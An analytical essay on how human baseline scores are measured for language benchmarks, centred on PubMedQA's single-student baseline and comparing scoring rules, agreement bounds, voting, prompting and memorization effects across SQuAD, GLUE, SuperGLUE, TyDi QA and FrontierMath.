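Everything so far suggests that the scores are too high, but there is also a reason to think that 78.0% is too low. The student who did not see the conclusion had to interpret a study's results, and the answer key mostly reflects how the study's authors interpreted them, so the student could lose marks for a reasonable interpretation that differed from theirs.

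Suppose an abstract reports that pain fell slightly more on a drug than on a placebo, with p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The annotation criteria call for "no" when there is no significant difference, so a student who sees only the results should answer "no". A second student, who also reads the abstract's conclusion that the drug "appears beneficial", answers "yes". If the two settle on "yes", the first student's "no" counts as an error in the answer key, even though it is defensible and arguably the better answer.

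*VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of labels for how one sentence relates to another, tries to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. It notes that the usual procedure treats any label an annotator gives up after discussion as an error. In this study, annotators wrote an explanation for each label and later judged everyone's explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of the explanations for it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* also used annotators' judgments of their own labels, and found that they were less likely to consider themselves wrong on ambiguous items.

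*PubMedQA* released the students' labels without explanations, so nobody can apply this method to its 110 disputed answers. If 25 of those answers were fair readings, the student without the conclusion answered 415 of the 500 questions acceptably, or 83.0%, before subtracting any shared mistakes.

Correcting the key would add one right answer to the student's total for each fair reading it rejected and remove one for each mistake it shared with the student. The 78.0% is therefore a lower bound on that student's accuracy only if there are at least as many rejected fair readings as shared mistakes. *PubMedQA*'s estimate implies about five shared mistakes on the test set, which five fair readings among the student's 110 errors would offset. If errors cluster as in the earlier example, there would be about 22 shared mistakes, and there may or may not be that many fair readings. A lower bound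 is harder to defend for the student who saw the conclusions, because that student had only 48 errors that could turn out to be fair readings and didn't have to guess how the authors had interpreted their results.

### What agreement can prove

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) distinguishes true agreement from reference agreement for language models that label data. True agreement is how often a label matches the truth, which nobody can observe directly. Reference agreement is how often it matches a human label, which may be wrong, yet benchmarks publish this figure as if it were true agreement.

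*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows what can be proved about the hidden figure from the observable one, with one result for annotators and another for models.

The result for annotators is a limit on how accurate they can be, given how often they agree. It assumes that when one annotator is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual, which is plausible if some questions are easier than others. If their true accuracies are A and B, the argument has three steps:

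1. Under the assumption, both are right on at least A × B of the questions.
2. Whenever both are right, they agree.
3. So the rate at which they agree is at least A × B.

Two people who are each 90% accurate must therefore agree at least 81% of the time. The medical students agreed on 68.4% to 78.0% of the questions, so the product of their true accuracies can't be higher than that. The geometric mean of their accuracies, which is the square root of this product, can be at most 82.7% to 88.3%. The published scores have a geometric mean of √(0.904 × 0.780) = 84.0%.

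At the lower end of that range, the published scores are too high to be the students' true accuracies. Their product is 70.5%, so both can be true only if the students agreed on at least 353 questions, which requires at least 11 questions where the discussion ended on a label neither student had chosen. If there were fewer and the assumption holds, at least one student was less accurate than the published score. The excess is at most about two points of agreement, which is within the sampling error for 500 questions, so it is a warning sign but far from proof. A key that marks every shared mistake as correct would also be expected to produce such an excess. The released labels could be used to count the questions that ended on a label neither student had chosen.

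(For larger groups, Xu and colleagues average the agreement over all pairs before taking the square root. Their strict version also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. With only two people, that makes the limit 91.8% to 94.3%, which is too loose to be useful here.)

For models, by contrast, agreement with an imperfect key is a lower bound on true accuracy if, on the questions where the key is wrong, the model answers correctly at least as often as it repeats the key's mistake. Only those questions can make the score differ from true accuracy. The model loses credit it deserves when it answers them correctly, and gains credit it doesn't deserve when it repeats the mistake.

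For example, suppose an answer key has 20 wrong labels out of 500 and a model matches the key on 400 questions. If the model answers 12 of those 20 questions correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on 5, it is actually right on 400 − 5 + 12 = 407 questions. If it answers 5 correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on 12, it is right on only 393.

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on questions with known answers. Ten crowdworkers named the most common color in 100 computer-generated images of colored shapes, and the most common shape in another 100. Both assumptions held. On the shape task, for instance, an annotator was right 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another annotator was right. The assumption about models held more narrowly for the weaker of two models, which was right 57.9% of the time where the human labels for shapes were wrong.

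They then applied both results to SNLI, a benchmark with three labels and five annotators for each of its 10,000 test items. The annotators' agreement implied an average accuracy of at most about 88%, or 90.4% on the strict version, while the best model matched the majority label 91.9% of the time. If the assumptions hold for SNLI too, that model was almost certainly more accurate than the average annotator.

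The result for models would apply equally to a person, and it describes the one situation in which a single annotator's score is a lower bound on that annotator's accuracy. But the person has to be able to disagree with the key where it is wrong. When the *PubMedQA* students shared a mistake, they put it in the key, so on those questions each of them always repeated the key's error and was never right. A third student who didn't help write the key could satisfy the condition, though a misleading abstract might still lead that student to the same mistake. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of answers known to be correct and having more annotators than possible labels, whereas *PubMedQA* had two annotators and three labels.

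## Which human score do other benchmarks report?

SQuAD, a reading test on Wikipedia paragraphs, became a model for many later question-answering benchmarks. Its human score also uses one answer per question. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected at least three answers to every question in the development and test sets, then treated the second answer as the human prediction and the others as the answer key. Many crowdworkers supplied those second answers, so the score measures how well a typical crowdworker does, while each of *PubMedQA*'s scores measures how well one particular student does.

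SQuAD reports human scores on two metrics, exact match and F1. Exact match requires the same words as an answer in the key, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words and is averaged over questions, so it differs from the F1 for labels in *PubMedQA*. Suppose the key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and a person marks "monsoon trough". Both of the person's words are in the key, so precision is 100%, but they cover only two of its four words (not counting "the"), so recall is 50%. F1 is 66.7% and exact match is zero. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human mismatches were of this kind, not real disagreements. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The human scores that models later had to beat were those for version 1.1 of the data, 82.3% and 91.2%.

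Holding out an answer also puts people at a small disadvantage, because the scoring rule compares a model's answer with all three human answers but a person's with only the other two. Suppose half of all people mark one phrase, half mark another, and the two phrases share no words. A random person matches at least one of two others 75% of the time. A model that picks between the phrases at random matches at least one of three people 87.5% of the time, a gain of 12.5 points that comes only from having one more answer to match.

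*NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD "using a different methodology", well below the 90.5% that SQuAD's developers had measured. The strongest published model at the time scored 77.8%, about 13 points below the higher human score and 3 points below the lower one.

Some later benchmarks hold out each answer in turn and score it against the others. *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart of SQuAD, has three answers per question, so it averages three human scores, for an F1 of 92.1% on its first test set. Averaging makes the score depend less on whose answer came second, but the result is still a score for one person at a time.

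*TyDi QA*, the benchmark in 11 languages, does much the same and calls the result "a lesser estimate of human performance". Its developers would have preferred a large pool of annotators, like the one used for the Natural Questions super-annotator, but couldn't afford one in every language. They compare each person's answer with those of two others, and acknowledge that this may underestimate human performance because a question can have several correct answers. If three people give three different correct answers, all three are marked wrong.

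### Majority votes

For SQuAD 2.0, the developers switched to voting. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer, and collected an average of 4.8 human answers to each development and test question. They chose the most common answer, and broke ties by preferring answering to declining and shorter answers to longer ones. They remark that the older score probably underestimates human accuracy because it evaluated a single person. *PubMedQA* made the same claim a year later.

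The voted score was 86.9% on exact match and 89.5% on F1. Exact match was 4.6 points higher than in version 1.1 and F1 was 1.7 points lower, but both the rule and the questions had changed. About half of the new test questions have no answer, and someone who correctly declines to answer gets full marks on both metrics without matching anyone's wording.

The gap between F1 and exact match can partly separate the two changes, because it comes only from answers whose words partly match. The gap was 8.9 points in version 1.1 and 2.6 points in version 2.0. Only 51% of the 2.0 test questions have an answer, so an overall gap of 2.6 points means a gap of about 5.1 points on those questions. The fall from 8.9 to 5.1 would be expected if voting picks out the most common wording, although the two test sets don't contain exactly the same articles.

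Voting probably helped less with the trick questions. Each was written so that its paragraph contained a decoy that looked like an answer, and about half of people's wrong answers to these questions were that decoy. If most readers choose the same decoy, voting doesn't correct the error.

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models passed the human F1 on version 1.1 in September 2018 and on version 2.0 in March 2019. The harder questions and the pooled baseline together delayed that point by six months. (The index describes the human baseline as a group of people answering multiple-choice questions. In fact, people marked phrases in a text, and the version 1.1 score used one person's answer to each question.)

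GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, covers nine language tasks, most of which involve judging a sentence or a pair of sentences. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on up to 500 test items per task, with five crowdworkers per item. They took the majority vote on eight tasks and the average rating on the ninth. People scored 87.1 on average, compared with 80.5 for BERT, a leading language model of the time.

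This score pools five people, but the paper's subtitle calls it "a conservative estimate" because the workers had only brief instructions and 20 practice examples. When judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they scored 66.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. Both scores are majority votes of five, so the choice of annotators can change the result by several points even under the same voting rule.

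People trailed BERT by the most when deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, scoring 80.4% to BERT's 89.3%. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched the answer key, so the workers had to guess how similar two questions had to be to count as the same, while BERT could learn this from 364,000 labeled examples. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, it scored 77.8%. Taking a majority vote of five workers doesn't solve this problem if none of them know the labeling convention.

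Nangia and Bowman also looked at the items on which all five workers agreed. The human average on these was 93.7 and BERT's was 83.5, so the human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. They suggest this may be because unclear instructions had been holding people back. But the selection also favors people, since their vote is least likely to be wrong when all five agree.

By July 2019, the best model had passed 87.1, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder suite. For tasks that needed new human scores, the paper used the majority vote of five crowdworkers on 100 test items per task, or on the full test set for one small task. For the other tasks, it used published scores. The human average was 89.8, and the paper's best model scored 71.5.

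Two of their choices made the human lead larger. Only workers who scored at or above the median in a practice round could take part, so roughly the weaker half never voted. The team also dropped several tasks on which BERT beat people or came close, including one on recognizing paraphrases where BERT scored 91.9% and people scored 84%. These choices were reasonable for a benchmark meant to leave models room to improve, but they mean the initial 18-point gap doesn't show how far people were ahead on language tasks in general.

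### Averages and best cases

One SuperGLUE task, Word-in-Context (WiC), reports an average human score. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Four people each judged 100 pairs and scored between 79% and 82%, and the benchmark reports 80%.

A majority vote might not have raised that score much. At a conference in Copenhagen, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 participants to judge six WiC pairs. One pair was "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". In the answer key, "fall" has the same meaning in both, but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Across the six pairs, individual answers matched the key 52% of the time, and the majority answer matched it on three. Six pairs are too few to establish how voting would work on the whole task, but the results show that it can fail where the key depends on fine distinctions that most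 people don't make.

Other benchmarks report the best result for each question. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes a test whose questions require facts from more than one article. Three graduate students answered each of 100 questions, with these results:

| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 80.7% | 82.3% |
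| Best of the three on each question | 91.0% | 91.8% |

The paper labels the second row of its results table an upper bound, but its text calls the same figures "the human performance". The exact-match figure is an any-correct score.

The two rows together show how much the students' errors overlapped. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed fewer than one question in 100, but they all missed nine. Some of those misses may be due to errors in the key or differences in wording. The rows don't determine what a majority vote would have scored. The students gave 242 right answers out of 300, and at least one student was right on 91 questions, so at least two were right on anywhere from 76 to 91. A vote could therefore have done worse than the average student or almost as well as the any-correct score.

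*HotpotQA* (2018), another benchmark that requires combining facts from different articles, has an even more generous rule. For 1,000 questions, its developers collected answers from at least three crowdworkers in addition to the original one. They scored the original worker's answer against the others and counted the best match, which gave an F1 of 91.4%. For their "upper bound", they scored every worker's answer this way and kept the highest score for each question, which gave an F1 of 98.8%.

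Under this rule, a question gets full marks whenever any two workers agree, whether or not they are right. On a yes/no question with four workers, at least two always agree, so random answers would score 100%. Only about 6% of the answers in *HotpotQA* are "yes" or "no", so this has little effect on the total. An any-correct score is stricter, because at least one worker has to match a fixed answer key.

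The rule makes the most difference on tasks where workers often disagree. Workers also had to mark the sentences that support their answer, which is a more subjective task. The original worker got both the answer and the sentences exactly right on 52.3% of questions, and the upper bound was 84.6%.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that choosing the most favorable split also changes the answer key. Its answers are no longer typical of the real evaluation set, so it isn't clear that any person or model could reach the upper bound. They recommend leaving the key as it would normally be and estimating the average score of a good strategy, as they did with the super-annotator.

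### What people have to read

The same scoring rule can give very different human scores depending on the task's conditions. In the main version of *TyDi QA*, an annotator searches a whole Wikipedia article for a short answer and has to say if there isn't one. The average human F1 is 70.1% over ten of the eleven languages, excluding English. In a simplified version, the annotator sees only the passage that contains the answer, and the average is 90.9%.

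The simplified version leaves out Japanese and Thai, which explains a little of the difference. The averages below cover the eight languages that both versions include, with mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, for comparison.

| | Whole article | Passage given |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72.8% | 90.9% |
| mBERT | 53.3% | 79.0% |
| Human lead | 19.5 points | 11.9 points |

People gained 18.1 points and mBERT gained 25.7, so the model looked closer to human level on the easier version. The human gain ranged from under 4 points in Telugu, where people already scored 93.3%, to over 25 in Korean.

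Having less to read explains only part of the gain. The simplified version also drops questions that have no answer and passages that fewer than two annotators chose, which removes many of the questions on which people disagree. It also scores answers by SQuAD's rules. *TyDi QA* doesn't give separate scores for each change, so nobody can tell how much of the 18.1 points comes from showing people the right passage. Still, the gain is larger than the 13.8 points that pooling 20 people added for long answers on Natural Questions, and about the same as the 18.2 points it added for short ones.

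### Have models really beaten people?

Declerck and colleagues argue that inconsistencies like these undermine claims of superhuman performance. They studied SuperGLUE and SQuAD in 2023, when the best systems outscored people on exact match by 8.3 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0. The table shows their figures for SuperGLUE's eight main tasks, with the highest score among the five leading systems.

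| Task | Human score based on | Test items people answered | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Vote of five | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CommitmentBank | Vote of five | 100 of 250 | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | Vote of five | 100 of 500 | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Vote of four | All 166 | Not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowdworkers, rule not stated | All 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
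| RTE | Vote of five | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Average of four | 300 of 1,400 | Not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Winograd Schema | Vote of five | All 146 | $23.75 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Their objections don't all imply an error in the same direction. A small sample makes a human score less precise, but it is as likely to make the score too high as too low. On BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage, the 95% interval for human accuracy is about 83% to 95%. The best system's 92.4% falls inside it, so the system's lead could be due to chance. On COPA, people got all 100 questions right, but a group with a true accuracy of 97% would do that about 5% of the time. On RTE, with 500 items, the system's lead of 2.4 points is only slightly larger than the margin of error of 2.1.

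The tasks use different scoring rules, which makes them hard to compare but doesn't explain why the systems were ahead. Six of the eight human scores are majority votes, and the only one known to be an average of individuals is on WiC, where people were ahead. The objection to the scoring is stronger for SQuAD 1.1, where Declerck and colleagues say that comparing one arbitrary annotator with two others probably makes the human score too low.

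Low pay would lower human scores by giving people a reason to hurry. The systems' largest leads were on MultiRC, where the pay is unknown, and ReCoRD, where it was $3.60 an hour. On the tasks that paid $23.75 an hour, the systems led by at most 3.4 points. That pattern fits the objection, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody repeated any of them at higher pay.

Errors in the key may matter more on MultiRC. Four people answered the entire test set and voted, so neither a small sample nor a single-annotator score can explain the 7.8-point gap. Readers mark each of several candidate answers as true or false. According to one passage, an art collector died at 81, but the key marks "81" as false and "80 years old" as true. Another question asks when the psychologist Albert Bandura won an award. The passage implies 2007, but the key also accepts 2002, the year of an unrelated survey.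 A careful reader loses marks on both questions. A system may still match the key by learning patterns from similar training examples, without any basis in the passage.

CommitmentBank asks whether a statement follows from a short text. In many of its items, the statement repeats words that follow a phrase such as "I don't think" in the text, and the key says "false". This pattern can confuse people, because not thinking that something is true doesn't make it false, but a system can learn it easily. A high score may then show that the system learned how the dataset works without showing that it reads better than people.

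Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for superhuman language understanding. They also concede that, without experiments under the right conditions, nobody could claim that people were still better. Their criticism concerned systems trained specifically for each task. ChatGPT, which had no such training, scored well below people at the time, with 64.6% on WiC and 58.0% on COPA.

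### One team or all eight

The FrontierMath competition, held in March 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, avoided several of these shortcomings. People and models were given the same 23 problems. Participants had to demonstrate exceptional mathematical ability. Each got at least $150, and the winning team got $1,000. Epoch AI published an average score and an any-correct score, so readers can see how much the scoring rule changes the result.

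The average team solved about 4.4 of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved five, all of which at least one team had also solved, so its lead over the average team was only about half a problem. (Even the "individual" score here is for a team of four or five people who could talk to each other.)

Each team had experts in only some of the subjects, so Epoch AI thinks the average of 19% is somewhat too low. It considers the any-correct score of 35% too generous, because people get eight attempts and the model gets one. A fairer comparison would give the model several attempts too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports such scores for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, on the full benchmark. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with one attempt, 43% in at least one of eight attempts, and 46% in at least one of 32.

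Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI also reweighted the teams' results to match the benchmark's mix.

| | One attempt | Any of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, competition problems | 19% | 35% |
| Teams, reweighted | about 30% | 52% |
| GPT-5, full benchmark | 29% | 43% |

On the reweighted figures, GPT-5 roughly equaled the average team but scored 9 points below all eight combined. One reason may be that eight teams with different expertise can answer a wider range of questions than eight runs of the same model.

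However, Epoch AI doubts that the reweighting works. The same method predicts that o4-mini-medium would score about 37% on the full benchmark, and it actually scored 19%. The easier competition problems may have been unusually easy for their level. If that inflated the teams' reweighted scores by the same factor, they would fall to about 15% and 27%, and GPT-5 would be ahead on both. With only 23 problems, there is no good way to check. (Much stronger models have come out since.)

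## What does a model show when it beats one annotator?

On *PubMedQA*, the human baseline is 78.0%, or 390 of 500 questions, from the medical student who answered without seeing the conclusions. Models passed it in December 2022. The official leaderboard runs to April 2024. For newer models, Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Gemini 3, and Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models from six developers in September 2026. The last column shows how far each system was from the student's 390 correct answers.

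| Date | System | Accuracy | Questions above or below the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | BioBERT | 68.1% | −50 |
| March 2022 | BioLinkBERT | 72.2% | −29 |
| November 2022 | Galactica (Meta) | 77.6% | −2 |
| December 2022 | Codex (OpenAI) | 78.2% | +1 |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | 79.0% | +5 |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 81.8% | +19 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt (Microsoft) | 82.0% | +20 |
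| April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 82.2% | +21 |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus (Alibaba) | 81.6% | +18 |

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that current models have reached expert level on this benchmark, although its only human score for this setting comes from one medical student.

Zhang and colleagues describe PubMed Reasoner as slightly better than human experts, but it isn't in the table because it searches for extra evidence. The version built on GPT-4o scored 78.32%, which would be 391.6 right answers out of 500, so the score must be an average over several runs or come from a different number of questions. The version built on Gemini 2.5 scored 77.26%, just below the student. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 3.12 points over GPT-4o on its own, citing the leaderboard for GPT-4o's score of 75.20%. But that is the leaderboard's score for the original GPT-4 from March 2023,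 and GPT-4o isn't on the leaderboard.

A model that scores above 78.0% may have read the evidence better than the student did. The higher score may also come from chance, combining several answers into one, or memorizing the published conclusions.

### How much could be luck?

GPT-4 with Medprompt matched the key on 20 more of the 500 questions than the student did. That difference is certain for these questions, but luck matters when generalizing it to other questions of the same kind. If the student and the model had answered separate samples of 500, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, more than the 4-point lead.

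The student and the model answered the same questions, so they can be compared more precisely by using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The student made 110 errors and the model made 90, and the result depends on how many questions both got wrong.

| Both wrong | Only the model right | Only the student right | Chance of a gap this large if they were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
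| 20 | 90 | 70 | 11% |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 7% |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 2.5% |
| 80 | 30 | 10 | 0.2% |

If the model's and the student's errors were unrelated, they would share about 20 errors, and the model's lead could easily be luck. If some abstracts are hard for everyone, they would share more, and the lead would be more convincing. The student's answers are public, so anyone with the model's answers could count the errors they share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM PubMedQA* has question-by-question results for 13 models, which would allow this comparison for each.

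Eleven systems on the leaderboard beat the student, but these results aren't independent, because each compares a system with the same student on the same questions. If the student missed ten questions through bad luck, every system's lead is ten questions too large. Correcting for this would erase Codex's lead of one question and Flan-PaLM's lead of five.

The top score on a leaderboard is also the best of many attempts, so it is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. Developers can inflate it further by adjusting their prompts until the test score rises. To guard against this, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, set aside a random 20% of each benchmark until they had finished designing Medprompt. Across nine medical datasets, Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the set-aside questions and 90.6% on the rest,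 so there is no sign that they had fitted the prompts to particular test questions.

### Five or eleven answers against one

The two best scores of 2023 both came from voting. Medprompt is a method for prompting GPT-4, and it works like this:

1. Find the five training questions most similar to the test question.
2. Show them to GPT-4 as worked examples, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier. (The method discards any example where that reasoning led to a wrong answer.)
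3. Ask the test question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options each time.
4. Take the most common answer.

This raised GPT-4's score on *PubMedQA* to 82.0%, from 75.2% with five fixed examples and no voting. Nori and colleagues measured the effect of each step only on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where voting added 2.2 points. If voting added the same amount on *PubMedQA*, the score without it would be 79.8%.

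*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training, got that same score with a single answer per question. A vote over eleven answers raised it to 81.8%. Without voting, the model's lead over the student is nine questions, about half as large.

Pooling eleven attempts at every question gave the model only ten more right answers. On yes/no questions, eleven voters who were each right 79.8% of the time and made independent errors would reach almost 99%, so the model's attempts clearly repeat most of the same mistakes. Different people probably share fewer mistakes, so voting may help them more. In the earlier yes/no examples, three people who were each right 78% of the time reached between 82% and 88% by voting. Three students who voted could plausibly match or beat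 the best pooled model scores of 2023.

Voting no longer explains the newest results. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro one attempt at each question, as the student had, and it still scored 82.2%.

Prompting can matter more than voting. Singhal and colleagues report five results for Med-PaLM 2:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Examples with written-out reasoning, vote of eleven | 74.0% |
| The model reads eleven of its own answers and writes new ones, followed by a vote | 75.0% |
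| Five examples without reasoning | 79.2% |
| Prompt improved using *PubMedQA*'s development questions, one answer | 79.8% |
| The same prompt, vote of eleven | 81.8% |

The same model scored 4 points below the student or almost 4 points above, depending on how the researchers prompted it. Changing the prompt gave it no new medical knowledge. Prompts developed on labeled questions can help a model reason, but they can also help it learn how the annotators distinguished "yes" from "maybe".

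The problem also occurs on other benchmarks. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) asked models seven versions of the same medical exam questions, for example with Roman numerals in place of letters or with no answer options. Models with high accuracy on the standard version often changed their answers on the others. The study left out *PubMedQA* because its questions don't convert to an open-ended format. Still, the results give reason to ask whether a model that outscores a person would still do so with a different prompt.

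### Better reading or fewer "maybe" answers?

*PubMedQA* has two main metrics, accuracy and macro-F1, but people who claim human-level performance usually cite only accuracy. Among the systems ranked above the student, the leaderboard lists a macro-F1 score for just one, a Microsoft system from January 2023 that combines GPT-3.5 with a model called Z-Code++. It scored higher than the student on accuracy, 79.6% to 78.0%, but much lower on macro-F1, 55.8% to 72.2%.

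The Microsoft system's 79.6% accuracy and 55.8% macro-F1 imply that it got no more than one or two "maybe" questions right. The test set has about 276 "yes" questions, 169 "no" questions and 55 "maybe" questions. A system that never answers "maybe" has an F1 of zero for that label, so with 79.6% accuracy its macro-F1 must be between about 54% and 57%. The Microsoft system's macro-F1 is in that range.

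The earlier estimates of the student's errors allow a rough comparison.

| | "Yes" and "no" questions (about 445) | "Maybe" questions (about 55) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 357–360 right | 30–33 right | 390 |
| GPT-3.5 with Z-Code++ | about 398 right | about 0 right | 398 |

The system gets about 30 fewer questions right than the annotator when the correct answer is "maybe" and about 40 more right on the rest, for an overall lead of eight. This trade raises its accuracy because only about one question in nine has "maybe" as its answer.

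The system seems to have read the evidence somewhat better. It mixed up "yes" and "no" on about 47 questions, compared with an estimated 60 to 67 for the student. The student also answered "maybe" on some 22 to 25 questions where the key has "yes" or "no", and might have got some of those wrong if forced to choose. But the student was better at recognizing when a drug works for some patients and not for others.

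Newer models may handle "maybe" questions much better. Google gives only accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on *PubMedQA*, so its 82.2% doesn't show whether it does. A model could reach 82% by getting 92% of the "yes" and "no" questions right and missing every "maybe".

Reading an abstract better is also different from knowing more medicine. Between versions 1 and 1.5, Google's small medical model, MedGemma 4B, improved from 64.4% to 69.1% on MedQA but fell from 73.4% to 67.6% on *PubMedQA*. Google notes that changing the prompt sometimes affected scores significantly, so a less suitable prompt may partly explain the drop.

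### Remembering the conclusion

The source papers' abstracts are public on PubMed, including their conclusions. A model trained on them could have memorized that preoperative statins seemed to reduce atrial fibrillation and answer "yes" without using the results it was given. In that case, the fairer human reference would be the 90.4% scored by the student who saw the conclusions.

A modest amount of recall could explain the models' lead. Suppose a model matches the student who scored 78.0% when it relies on the abstract alone, and matches the other student when it recalls the conclusion. Each recalled conclusion then adds 0.124 correct answers on average, so the model would need to recall about 160 of the 500 conclusions, or 32%, to reach 82.0%.

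Training on PubMed text isn't enough on its own to beat the student, though. According to *PubMedQA*, BioBERT had already trained on PubMed abstracts and full articles in 2019 and still scored 10 points lower. Larger models remember more of their training text, so it matters whether they remember these papers.

GPT-4 scored 39.6% when Xiong and colleagues tested it on the titles alone, but whether that score is evidence of recall depends on how GPT-4 answered when it couldn't recall the answer. If it answered "maybe" on those questions, it would have been right on only about 11% of them, and a score of 39.6% would fit a model that recalled the answers to roughly 32% of the questions. That is enough to explain Medprompt's lead. If it usually guessed "yes", it should have scored at least 55% without any recall, so 39.6% would not be evidence of recall. A count of its "yes", "no" and "maybe"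 answers would help to distinguish these cases.

Developers have looked for recall more directly. Singhal and colleagues searched Med-PaLM 2's training text for each test question, counting a match if the whole question or at least 512 consecutive characters appeared. They found matches for six of the 500 *PubMedQA* questions, and the model answered four of those six correctly. The search could miss copies with different formatting, but the result is still evidence against widespread recall in that model. Nori and colleagues report that an earlier test of GPT-4's output found no signs of memorization, but they add that such tests can't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the questions.

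Nananukul and Kejriwal tried another approach, showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. On three other medical benchmarks, the strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the rest. The method can't work on *PubMedQA* because the options are always "yes", "no" and "maybe".

Some evidence suggests that models remember published medical findings in general. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions drawn from systematic reviews, which pool earlier studies. Its accuracy was about 50% for reviews with fewer than 10 citations and nearly 80% for those with more than 100. Other papers and websites repeat the findings of highly cited reviews, so a model has more chances to learn them. But those reviews may also have clearer findings,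 so the pattern doesn't prove that the model remembered them.

A more direct test would change the evidence, for example by swapping the two rates in the statin abstract so that atrial fibrillation was significantly more common in the statin group. A model that relied on the abstract would change its answer from "yes" to "no", while one that relied on memory would still answer "yes". Doing this for a few hundred abstracts would show how often memory overrides the text. The test could still miss cases where a model uses memory only to settle an unclear result.

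Searching can also supply the conclusion, but this seems to have helped PubMed Reasoner little. Zhang and colleagues found that in 54.1% of its errors, the system had retrieved no articles, often because its query was too specific. In another test, they gave the Gemini version the abstracts of the top 20 search results, and it scored 67.2%, well below the 75.6% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored without searching. The score would probably have been much higher if those abstracts had usually included the source paper's conclusion.

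Like Xiong and colleagues' test, *SEMA-RAG* (2026) leaves out the original abstracts, and it labels this version of the benchmark PubMedQA\*. Scores on PubMedQA\* aren't comparable with the student's 78.0%.

### Why have scores stayed near 82%?

The best scores on *PubMedQA* barely changed between late 2023 and September 2026, while scores on MedQA kept rising.

| | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
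| GPT-4 with five examples, 2023 | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt, 2023 | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2026 | 82.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, 2026 | 81.6% | 94.7% |

Part of the plateau comes from comparing different methods. Medprompt used selected examples and a vote over five answers, while Google asked Gemini 3 Pro each question once. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points higher on *PubMedQA* than GPT-4 did without voting. But an earlier version of GPT-4, not yet trained to behave as an assistant, had already scored 80.4% in April 2023 with five examples and no vote. Three years later, Gemini 3 Pro beat that version by less than 2 points on *PubMedQA* and by 9 points on MedQA.

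Weak and strong models also score unusually close together on *PubMedQA*. The models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored from 67.5% to 94.7% on MedQA, but only from 74.8% to 81.6% on *PubMedQA*. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical exam, the first MedGemma 4B scored 14.2% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.2%, but they were less than 9 points apart on *PubMedQA*. This would make sense if most of the questions are easy for any model that can follow an abstract, and many of the others are nearly impossible to answer the way the answer key does.

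Singhal and colleagues think that the remaining errors of strong models are largely due to noise in the labels, and cite the human score of 78.0% as support. That score is weak evidence for noise, because the student answered without seeing the conclusion and may have made errors for that reason. According to the earlier estimates, the test set has between 5 and 22 wrong labels. A model that scores 82% makes 90 errors, so even if all 22 wrong labels counted against it, they would account for only about a quarter of its errors.

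"Maybe" questions could account for more of the errors, because a model can't infer from better medical reasoning how the two students separated "maybe" from the other labels. If a strong model missed two thirds of the 55 or so "maybe" questions, those would make up about 37 of its 90 errors.

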